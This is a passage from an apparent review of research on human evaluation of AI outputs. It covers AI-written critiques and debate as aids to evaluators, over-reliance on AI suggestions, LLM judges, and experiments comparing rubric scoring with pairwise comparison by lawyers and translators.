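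Evaluators who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who weren't. The people who had hidden the flaws checked the lists, in case evaluators had accepted false criticisms. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid with assistance and 73% without it, so most of the extra flaws were real. They also found that assisted evaluators had caught the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help.

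This is stronger evidence that critiques save effort than that they replace knowledge. The evaluators had the full text and could have found the flaws by reading it carefully, but the researchers had told them to read only as much as they needed. The study also doesn't show whether critiques improve pairwise comparisons. Saunders and colleagues tried a comparison task first and found it harder to work with.

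Two years later, OpenAI researchers tested critiques on a task that does require expertise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught many more of the hidden bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and less to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with some software libraries.

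On a separate set of naturally occurring bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but their reviews were no more complete than its critiques. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, where 50% would mean the help made no difference.

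McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than flawless. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The gap overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the model had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

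### Asking a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues let people question a chatbot while answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer each question. Their results were encouraging:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
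| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing better alone than the model did. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which could have taught participants when to trust the chatbot, but real evaluators of hard questions don't get that feedback.

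Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and offered a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, which would give higher scores than either people or the model alone, even if no one spotted a bad argument. On the exam questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model, but harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this pattern isn't conclusive.

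Recchia and colleagues ran a stricter test using topics that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and told them the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, the chatbot answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but copying the chatbot's direct answers would have scored 75%.

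A little algebra shows why it is hard to beat a good assistant. Suppose the assistant is right with probability p, and evaluators reject its answer with probability w when it is wrong and m when it is right. On a two-way question, their accuracy is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w

This is higher than p only if

w / m > p / (1 − p)

To be more accurate than an assistant that is right 75% of the time, evaluators have to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study ended up correct on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers, so the ratio was about two. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

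Evaluators therefore need to become much more discerning as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a related result from four games that pit an overseer against a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

### Debates with human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result for debate. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Software checked each of the debaters' quotations against the story and showed the judge whether it matched.

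Judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. They were right 78% of the time with a single adviser, whom the researchers told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. People who could read the stories had scored about the same as judges with debate, 89%, on similar questions. However, these judges weren't typical crowd workers. The researchers had kept 21 of 30 after a training period, based on their agreement with others and the quality of their explanations.

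The adviser was also a weak baseline, because a real assistant chooses which side to argue and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten a leading modern model that chose its own side.

More recent experiments have tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate moved them towards the truth more effectively than a single adviser did, and their accuracy with debate was 70.1%. Language models assigned similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

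*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 507 people. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants held a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. Neither side had a hidden text to quote from, so participants had to decide which side knew more and argued better.

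Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Participants in the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have improved their score. The final gap of about nine points between debate and the single adviser could easily be due to chance in groups of around 100 people.

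Another group in the study provides somewhat better evidence. These participants read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began. The increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy started above 50%, so confusion can't explain the increase.

Debate therefore seems to help people a little when they can't check the facts, and a lot when the debaters can quote from a source that settles the question. Khan and colleagues also had trained judges and easier questions to settle, so the studies differ in more than the evidence available. But the newer results give no reason to think a lay judge can replace an expert just by listening to two well-argued cases.

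### When evaluators adopt the assistant's mistakes

The main objection to AI assistance is that it can replace people's varied mistakes with the assistant's. If all the evaluators read the same faulty critique, many will make the same error. They may then agree more often even though they are less accurate, and pooling their verdicts won't remove the error.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Participants saw tables from company reports with values that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers controlled which values were wrong. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to enter the correct figure.

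Participants who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong values. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier found errors more reliably than people who liked automation. The task required little expertise because the right figure was in the table. People can therefore over-rely on AI even when the evidence is in front of them.

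If an evaluation screen requires evaluators to write an explanation only when they disagree with an AI critique, agreeing is less work. Requiring an explanation either way would remove that incentive to agree, but it would make the task longer.

Recchia and colleagues found that letting people do research didn't prevent over-reliance either. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took support for any part of it as support for the conclusion. Half of them also received research questions suggested by GPT-4, but this group scored 73% and the others 74%. Ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. This group was small, but its score suggests that reading GPT-4's answer added little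 to what people could find for themselves.

### Keeping the evaluator's judgement independent

Showing people the case against the assistant's answer as well as the case for it can reduce over-reliance. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the chatbot. They did better than the other participants on questions the chatbot had got wrong, with no clear loss on the rest. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less closely.

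Evaluators can also judge a critique of a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped in experiments with people, and suggests that it works partly because people find comparing items easier than judging a single one. But an evaluator who can't check the facts in the first critique may not be able to check those in the second.

Evaluators can also record a verdict before they see any assistance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave their own estimates first in both experiments and still followed wrong answers, so it isn't enough on its own. A more certain benefit is that researchers can count how many correct verdicts evaluators changed to wrong ones after seeing the assistance. Evaluators should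 still see neutral context, such as the warfarin conversation, before giving their first verdict.

Researchers can also keep evaluators' judgements independent. Carro and colleagues found that group discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 63% before and 62% after. When they instead combined separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy was 43% before the debate and 63% after.

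The most successful approach so far gives people evidence without the AI's opinion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's language model Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of the workers was right on 80.6%. The fact-checker was much less accurate when repeated runs gave different verdicts, so the researchers used its verdict only when more than 62% of the runs agreed and left the other 280 sentences to people. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so the combination raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

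The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. Workers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The gain was small because people judged only 280 of the sentences, and it implies an accuracy of about 85% on those.

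Here, unlike in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people with AI assistance beat the AI alone. They had evidence they could check, and they judged only the cases in which the AI was unsure. This approach would miss errors that the AI makes confidently, and it works less well for questions that no web page answers. As the workers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

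## How evaluation designs are compared without an answer key

The experiments on AI assistance mostly used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how often people were right. They can't do this for a persuasive legal brief or a moving short story. If lawyers who compare two briefs prefer A, but lawyers who score them with a rubric give B more points, there is no neutral list of good briefs to show which result is correct. Yang and colleagues explain that each evaluation method is itself a definition of quality, so it can't also be the standard for judging other methods.

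The same problem affects the choice of evaluators and screens, as it did in the studies that measured lay people by their agreement with experts. Researchers therefore fall back on indirect yardsticks:

| Yardstick | What researchers measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often evaluators give the same verdict | Mistakes that everyone makes, and real differences in taste |
| External answer | How often verdicts match a fact, a test result or an exam mark | Qualities that have no such answer |
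| Built-in difference | How often evaluators prefer the output that the researcher made better | Whether they noticed the quality or a side effect of how the researcher produced it |
| Stability | Whether a repeat of the study ranks the systems in the same order | Biases that repeat too |
| Sensitivity | How many judgements or hours it takes to separate two systems | Whether evaluators separated them for a good reason |

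### When agreement is misleading

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use agreement to decide whether an LLM judge can replace people. They assume that no trustworthy answers are available, so they use the group's own answers instead. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's answers or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. The model passes if it does at least as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons, with a small allowance for being cheaper. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed.

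This test rewards agreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Filtering out "unreliable" crowd workers can do the same. If most lay annotators make the same mistake about ibuprofen, a model that shares it is closer to the group than a lone pharmacist who gets it right, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that uses a single expert as the benchmark, which avoids this problem but assumes that the expert is right.

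*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that LLM judges can agree with each other and still predict people's judgements poorly. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, wrote one story, and a comparison model wrote the other from the same premise. The researchers also built an LLM judge, choosing the versions that best matched people's ratings of an earlier set of stories.

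The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students preferred it only 55% of the time. In the 20 pairs from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the students preferred the reasoning model's story 43% of the time, but the judge scored it higher in 19 pairs. All five versions of the judge strongly favored the reasoning model, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the disagreement with the students. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with short sentences. The students also leaned toward such stories, so the judge may have exaggerated a mild human preference.

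### When people disagree for good reasons

The students hardly agreed with each other. When asked which story they preferred overall, two students chose the same one 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.038. Earlier readers using the same criteria had reached an alpha of about 0.72, but the stories they read differed much more in quality.

Some of this disagreement came from differences in taste. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, a gap far too large to be due to chance with 60 pairs. The students also seemed to value different things. Two students' overall preferences depended relatively heavily on how engaging and authentic a story was, while two others gave weight to all the criteria. Given these differences, a single "correct" ranking of the stories would misrepresent most of the readers.

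Some of the disagreement was probably noise. The students had to choose even when they had no preference, and at least one spent a median of only 108 seconds per pair to read two stories of about 500 words each and answer six questions. A simple way to separate taste from noise is to show people some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. The disagreement is mostly taste if they usually repeat their own verdicts but still disagree with each other, and mostly noise if they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others.

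Experts who judged research reports agreed more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long AI-written reports. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Experts who agree about facts but differ in taste would produce this pattern. The researchers had kept only the best two reports for each question, which makes agreement harder.

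Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these verdicts, but the limit is higher because their final labels are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than single votes. If one report in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it about 83% of the time, two experts will agree on roughly 71% of pairs, but a perfect judge would match the majority vote on about 92%. Their best model matched it on 66%, so it may have had much more room to improve than they suggest.

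Agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank reports on scientific questions, with ties allowed. The experts agreed 55.0% of the time when a tie from one expert and a preference from another counted as disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule. The researchers describe the lenient rule as half credit, but half credit could raise 55.0% to 77.5% at most, so they presumably gave full credit. Agreement also rose when the researchers compared only three systems of clearly different quality. Comparing a figure of 55% from one study with 71% from another is therefore almost no help in judging which design is better, unless both studies used the same outputs and counted ties in the same way.

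### External answers and built-in differences

When an external answer exists, evaluators' agreement can be checked against it. A list of drug interactions can show which of two answers to a question about headaches is safer, but not which is clearer. Evaluators who do well on questions with checkable answers may still do badly on those without, which are usually the ones people want human judgement for.

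Judging evaluation methods against a poor external answer can be worse than having no answer. Yang and colleagues considered asking lawyers which of two briefs came from the side that won the case. But the outcome also depends on the facts and the law, so the better brief can lose. A method might predict the winner well by detecting the strength of the case, or predict it badly while still measuring the quality of the writing.

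Researchers can also create the difference in quality themselves. Researchers testing AI critiques hid flaws in summaries and bugs in code, and Yang and colleagues had a model write legal work at three levels of quality. This avoids choosing one of the competing methods as the standard, but evaluators may respond to a side effect of the change. For example, if researchers make answers worse by deleting paragraphs, an evaluator who always picks the longer answer will get a perfect score.

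The choice of planted errors can also determine which evaluation design looks better. Crowd workers will look about as good as pharmacists if every error is a spelling mistake, but much worse if every error is a rare drug interaction. A fair test needs a mix of errors that resembles the ones models make, and someone has to judge what that mix is.

### Stable rankings

Stability can be measured without an answer key, because this only requires running the same evaluation more than once. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied stability using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, based on professional translators' error marks. Three translators had rated all the systems' versions of each document. The researchers could therefore draw different subsets of the ratings to simulate many smaller studies and see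 how often the studies' results agreed.

Stable ranking probability compares two simulated studies with the same design at a time. Suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. The other study passes the test only if it also ranks both A above B and C above D, although its differences needn't be significant. Its value is the share of these tests that studies with that design pass.

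Giving all the translations of a document to the same translator to rate made rankings much more stable than assigning them without restriction. For English to German, it roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking. The rater's severity again cancels out, even though the translations were scored rather than compared directly. For a fixed number of ratings, rating many documents once was also better than rating half as many twice. This may not hold for crowd workers, whose single ratings are noisier than those of professionals.

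A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, ranking systems alphabetically would give the same order every time. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a design that makes rankings more stable could move them away from the true order. Their measure would also give a perfect score to a design too crude to detect any significant differences, because a repeat would have no findings to contradict. *STABLEVAL* (2026) avoids this by defining a method as perfectly stable only if the whole ranking stays the same when different subsets of evaluators supply the judgements.

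### How pooling magnifies small differences

Suppose that evaluators using format X pick the better output 67% of the time and those using format Y pick it 54% of the time. These are close to the rates that Yang and colleagues found for lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores. If n evaluators judge independently, n is odd and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

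P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k evaluators are right. The results for different numbers of evaluators are:

| Evaluators | Majority right, format X | Majority right, format Y | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 13 |
| 5 | 80% | 57% | 22 |
| 17 | 93% | 63% | 30 |
| 101 | over 99% | 79% | 21 |
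| 401 | over 99% | 95% | 5 |

With 17 evaluators, about the number of comparisons Yang and colleagues collected for each pair of quality levels, a gap of 13 points becomes one of 30. Format X now looks almost perfect and format Y not much better than guessing, although no individual has become any better or worse. With 401 evaluators, the formats look nearly the same. A system-level figure therefore depends on how many judgements the researchers pooled as well as on the design, and readers need the item-level figure beside it. (Researchers usually average rubric scores instead of counting votes, so the numbers for format Y are only an illustration of what would happen with rubrics.)

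The table assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently. If they are all wrong about the same 33% of pairs, the majority vote is right 67% of the time however many people vote. Real evaluators fall somewhere between these two cases.

Hwang and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with experts less on individual questions (Kendall's tau of 0.25) than on the ranking of six systems (0.40). Leaving out one system, the research assistant Elicit, raised the ranking correlation to 0.70. The researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike, and they suspect this made experts less likely to prefer Elicit's. With so few systems, one unusual system can change how good an evaluation method appears to be.

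### How quickly a method separates two systems

A developer may care less about ideal measurement than about finding out by Friday whether a new model beats the old one. If evaluators prefer the new model at a rate w, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish w from an even split is roughly

n ≈ 1 / (w − 0.5)²

A method that gives a 60% win rate needs about 100 comparisons, and one that gives 55% needs about 400. The total time also depends on how long each comparison takes. A careful method that takes six minutes per comparison and gives 60% needs 10 hours, while a quick one that takes two minutes and gives 55% needs about 13.

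Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared methods in this way using Facebook's BlenderBot and related models. These chatbots are now very old, but the study is a useful warning against looking for one best method. Crowd workers either compared two bots or rated one at a time, and they gave their verdicts either after each reply or on a whole conversation. The researchers tested each method on three pairs of bots. BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters faced a version of itself that could give shorter replies, a version with 90 million parameters, and a model with no training on dialogue. The table shows how often it won when the question was which bot people would prefer to talk to for a long time:

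| Opponent | Compare each reply | Compare whole conversations | Rate each reply | Rate whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

A different method gave the clearest result for each opponent. Differences in length were easiest to see side by side. The bot without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context, and people noticed this most when they were in the middle of the conversation and had a sensible alternative in front of them. For the smaller version, all the differences were slight, and rating whole conversations did best. (A fifth method, in which people compared conversations that each bot had held with itself, gave 82%, 55% and 66%.)

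Some of the figures for single replies come from pooling the verdicts within each conversation. Smith and colleagues left out the opening replies and counted a conversation as a win if the bot won most of the remaining turns. Against the version with shorter replies, the bot won 67% of individual turns and 74% of conversations. If each conversation had five independent verdicts, a 67% win rate per turn would have led to wins in 80% of conversations, so verdicts within a conversation were evidently not independent.

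The study also assumed that the full BlenderBot was better, and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a better method. This assumption is reasonable when the other bot talks nonsense, but less so when it only gives shorter replies. If people prefer long replies regardless of quality, the most "sensitive" method may be the one that brings out this bias most strongly. The LLM judge of the short stories would have scored very well by this measure, because it separated the reasoning models from the others almost every time.

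### A fair experiment

The arguments for comparison, for experts and for more context could all be tested in one experiment that varies the three choices independently. With two options for each, there are eight combinations, from non-experts scoring answers on a bare screen to experts comparing them on a full one. The answers should contain several kinds of planted error. If the arguments in favour of experts and context are right, evaluators should notice them as follows, where the full screen shows the earlier conversation and some notes on drug interactions:

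| Planted error | Non-expert, bare screen | Non-expert, full screen | Expert, bare screen | Expert, full screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It recommends ibuprofen to someone who mentioned warfarin earlier | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It gives a dangerous dose that the notes don't cover | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Reporting results separately for each kind of error would show which arguments are supported. A single accuracy figure would mostly reflect how many errors of each kind the researchers had planted.

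Researchers can't assign expertise at random, but they can recruit experts and non-experts and then randomly assign formats and screens within each group. Yang and colleagues had each lawyer alternate between comparing and scoring on successive tasks, in random order, so that differences between lawyers wouldn't be mistaken for differences between formats. Lawyers could skip individual tasks but couldn't avoid either format. Alternating works less well for testing context, because people can't forget what they saw on a fuller screen, so researchers need different people or different questions for each screen. Each person who scores should score both answers to a question, so that their severity affects both equally, as it does in a comparison. Otherwise, comparison will have an advantage that scoring could have matched.

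The cost of a judgement depends on the format and the evaluator, so an equal number of judgements doesn't mean an equal budget. The fairest approach is probably to spend the same amount of money on every combination and also report the hours. All the combinations should run at the same time. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single bots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online.

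Researchers should randomise the left-right position of answers and the order of questions, since people may favour the answer they read first and may tire as they go. Ties should be treated the same way in scoring and in pairwise comparison. Two answers that both score 80 are tied, so people comparing answers directly should also be able to declare a tie. Before collecting data, researchers should decide how much credit a tie gets.

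The statistics have to allow for the fact that the same people judge many items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) warns that ignoring differences between annotators produces too many false positives. Suppose 20 people make 50 judgements each, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.05. The 1,000 judgements then carry about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 290

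independent ones, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 3 points to nearly 6. Yang and colleagues handled this with a hierarchical bootstrap: they repeatedly drew a random sample of lawyers, then a random sample of each lawyer's tasks, and recalculated the result each time. A mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and items vary, is another option.

The most useful results would be the interactions, which show whether one choice changes the effect of another. Suppose showing more context on the screen raises non-experts' accuracy from 55% to 80% and experts' from 60% to 90%. The added context helps non-experts a great deal, but it also widens the gap between the groups from 5 points to 10. An experiment with only non-experts would miss this. However, in a balanced experiment, estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect of a single choice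 takes about four times as many judgements.

A brief literature search found no study that crosses all three choices. The closest, by Hwang and colleagues, varied expertise and format but not context. Their experts first ranked reports on randomly assigned questions. Later they also judged each report on separate criteria, such as completeness, for questions near their own field and then for questions they had written themselves. This varied expertise while keeping the same people, but the questions and one of the systems also changed.

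The automatic grader matched the experts' overall preferences on 65% of pairs for questions near their field and 57% for their own questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader judges more like a general researcher than a deep specialist, but with only 60 and 75 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. On some criteria, it mattered much more whether experts ranked the answers overall or rated each criterion separately. For questions near the experts' field, the grader's coverage scores matched the experts' overall rankings on 25% of pairs and the experts' coverage ratings on 58%. An overall preference is therefore a poor check on a grader that scores one particular quality.

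## Studies that test answer formats directly

Several studies have varied the answer format while keeping the evaluators and the material roughly the same. Most used professionals, so the results may not apply to lay evaluators, who have less knowledge to rely on when a format gives little guidance.

### Lawyers judging three versions of the same work

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms and took part pro bono, and the rest were recruited through a data company. The 30 tasks included making an indemnification clause more favourable to a client and drafting questions for potential jurors. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions about six qualities such as analytical depth, precision and the handling of ambiguity.

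On each task, a lawyer saw one version at each level. The lawyer then either scored all three with a rubric or compared all three pairs, without the option of a tie. The results favoured comparison on every measure:

| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
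| Median time per judgement | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

Guessing would give 50% on the first measure and 0 on the second. Tied rubric scores counted as half right. The gap of about 13 points in single judgements has a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in how harshly the lawyers scored can't explain the poor rubric ranking either, because each lawyer scored all three versions.

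The gap in rank correlation looks far more dramatic, partly because the researchers pooled many lawyers' judgements before ranking the levels. Three outputs also leave very little room between success and failure. Spearman's rank correlation for three items is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

There are only six possible orders without ties, and they produce just four values:

| Order | Number of such orders | ρ |
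|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| One pair of neighbours swapped | 2 | 0.5 |
| The top or bottom version moved to the opposite end | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fully reversed | 1 | −1 |

A single swap therefore lowers a task's score by half a point. If the lawyers' comparisons had produced the correct order on 25 tasks and one swap in each of the other five, the average would have been 0.917, close to the actual figure. The rubric average of 0.150 is hard to distinguish from zero, since 30 random orders would average at least that much about one time in eight.

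In the pooled results, comparisons put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 97% of tasks, "good" above "intermediate" on 93% and "excellent" above "good" on 83%. Average rubric scores gave the same orderings on 57%, 60% and 53% of tasks, respectively.

The researchers deliberately made the levels hard to tell apart. In their preliminary check, GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" work 69 times out of 100. Other ways of varying quality, such as using larger and smaller models, raised that figure to as much as 90, but they might have made comparison too easy. The test therefore involved fairly fine differences in quality, so it doesn't show that lawyers using a rubric would miss a memo that cites a repealed statute.

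### Would another rubric have done better?

Legal experts had written the rubrics before the study for a private collection of tasks belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. Each rubric contained between two and 26 criteria for assessing whether an answer did what the task required. The experts didn't know that anyone would later use the rubrics to distinguish between three versions produced by the same model.

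Yang and colleagues found that versions from different quality levels received the same points on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time. The "excellent" version earned more points on a criterion than the "intermediate" one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. If a criterion only requires a memo to mention a filing deadline, a memo that also explains the consequences of missing it gets the same points as one that doesn't.

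The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. Scores were spread over the whole range, so the rubrics weren't too easy. Lawyers who happened to score the same output agreed moderately, with a reliability of 0.442. They seem to have applied the criteria with some consistency, but their scores barely reflected the differences under test.

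The AI judge GPT-5.4 gave better versions more positive points but, unexpectedly, also deducted more for faults, an average of 3.0 points from "excellent" work and 1.9 from "intermediate". Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which it scored "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%, but hardly changed the lawyers' results. Longer answers offer more places to find fault, so a rubric that caps positive points but not deductions can lower the scores of thorough answers.

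All eight AI judges did better when comparing than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level 89% of the time in comparisons and 47% of the time with rubrics. This makes the lawyers' fatigue or dislike of forms a less likely explanation for the result. But every judge used the same rubrics, so their agreement adds little evidence about rubrics in general. A fairer test would give several teams of lawyers the same brief, let each team write and pilot its own rubrics, and measure how much the results varied.

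### How much of the preference was about length?

The higher-level version was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" versions were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. The lawyers chose the higher-level version only 67% of the time, so they weren't consistently choosing the longer one. That share also didn't rise steadily with the difference in length. It was 64% for the quarter of pairs closest in length, 71% for the third quarter and 66% for the quarter furthest apart.

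To test the effect of length more directly, Yang and colleagues invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, with one change. The "excellent" version stayed the same, while Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by as much as it had previously been shorter. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 2,000. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgements:

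| Pair | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" and "intermediate" | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| "Excellent" and "good" | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers split the original preference into a part that reverses with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the original preference exceeded chance. Under this model, lawyers would choose the "excellent" version 57% of the time if both versions were the same length.

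That is uncomfortably close to the 54% they achieved with rubrics, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Nobody scored the rewritten versions with a rubric, and rubrics that reward completeness may also favour length. The 66% is also a rough estimate. The confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%, and the model assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it.

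The 66% may not all be bias. A memo that covers four exceptions is longer than one that covers two, and it may be better because it covers more. The rewriting could also have improved the weaker versions, because a model asked for twice as many words may add useful analysis. In a cleaner test, a lawyer would shorten the excellent version without removing any substance, and colleagues would then say whether they still preferred it.

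Judging by the times, some lawyers may have relied on quick impressions. In half of the original comparisons, the two outputs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Reading just those extra words at 250 words a minute would take longer than the median comparison did. Each version appeared in two of the three pairs, so lawyers could rely on what they had already read, but many must have skimmed. Comparison was probably faster partly because lawyers using rubrics spent more time checking the text.

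### The most experienced lawyers

Lawyers with more experience chose the supposedly better versions less often:

| Years in practice | Favoured the higher level when comparing | Favoured the higher level with a rubric | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% | 10 |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 19 |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12 |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17 |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 9 |
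| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5 |

The first and fifth groups have only three people each. Still, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience did only slightly better than chance in either format. They may have been careless or less familiar with this kind of drafting, which senior lawyers often delegate. They may also have preferred a shorter memo, in which case the study counted a reasonable professional judgement as an error.

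The researchers defined quality through their instructions to Claude, and one transactional lawyer with over 30 years' experience confirmed that the resulting differences were realistic. If many senior lawyers disagree with that definition, a format that recovers the intended order isn't necessarily better at finding good legal work. Asking these lawyers to explain a few of their choices would have helped.

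### Marking errors one translation at a time or side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested a format between the two that the lawyers used. Professional translators judged news translations in three ways. In single marking, they saw one translation and marked its errors by type and severity. In side-by-side marking, they saw two translations of the same text and marked the errors in both. In the third format, they saw two translations and only chose whether one was better, one was much better, or the two were tied.

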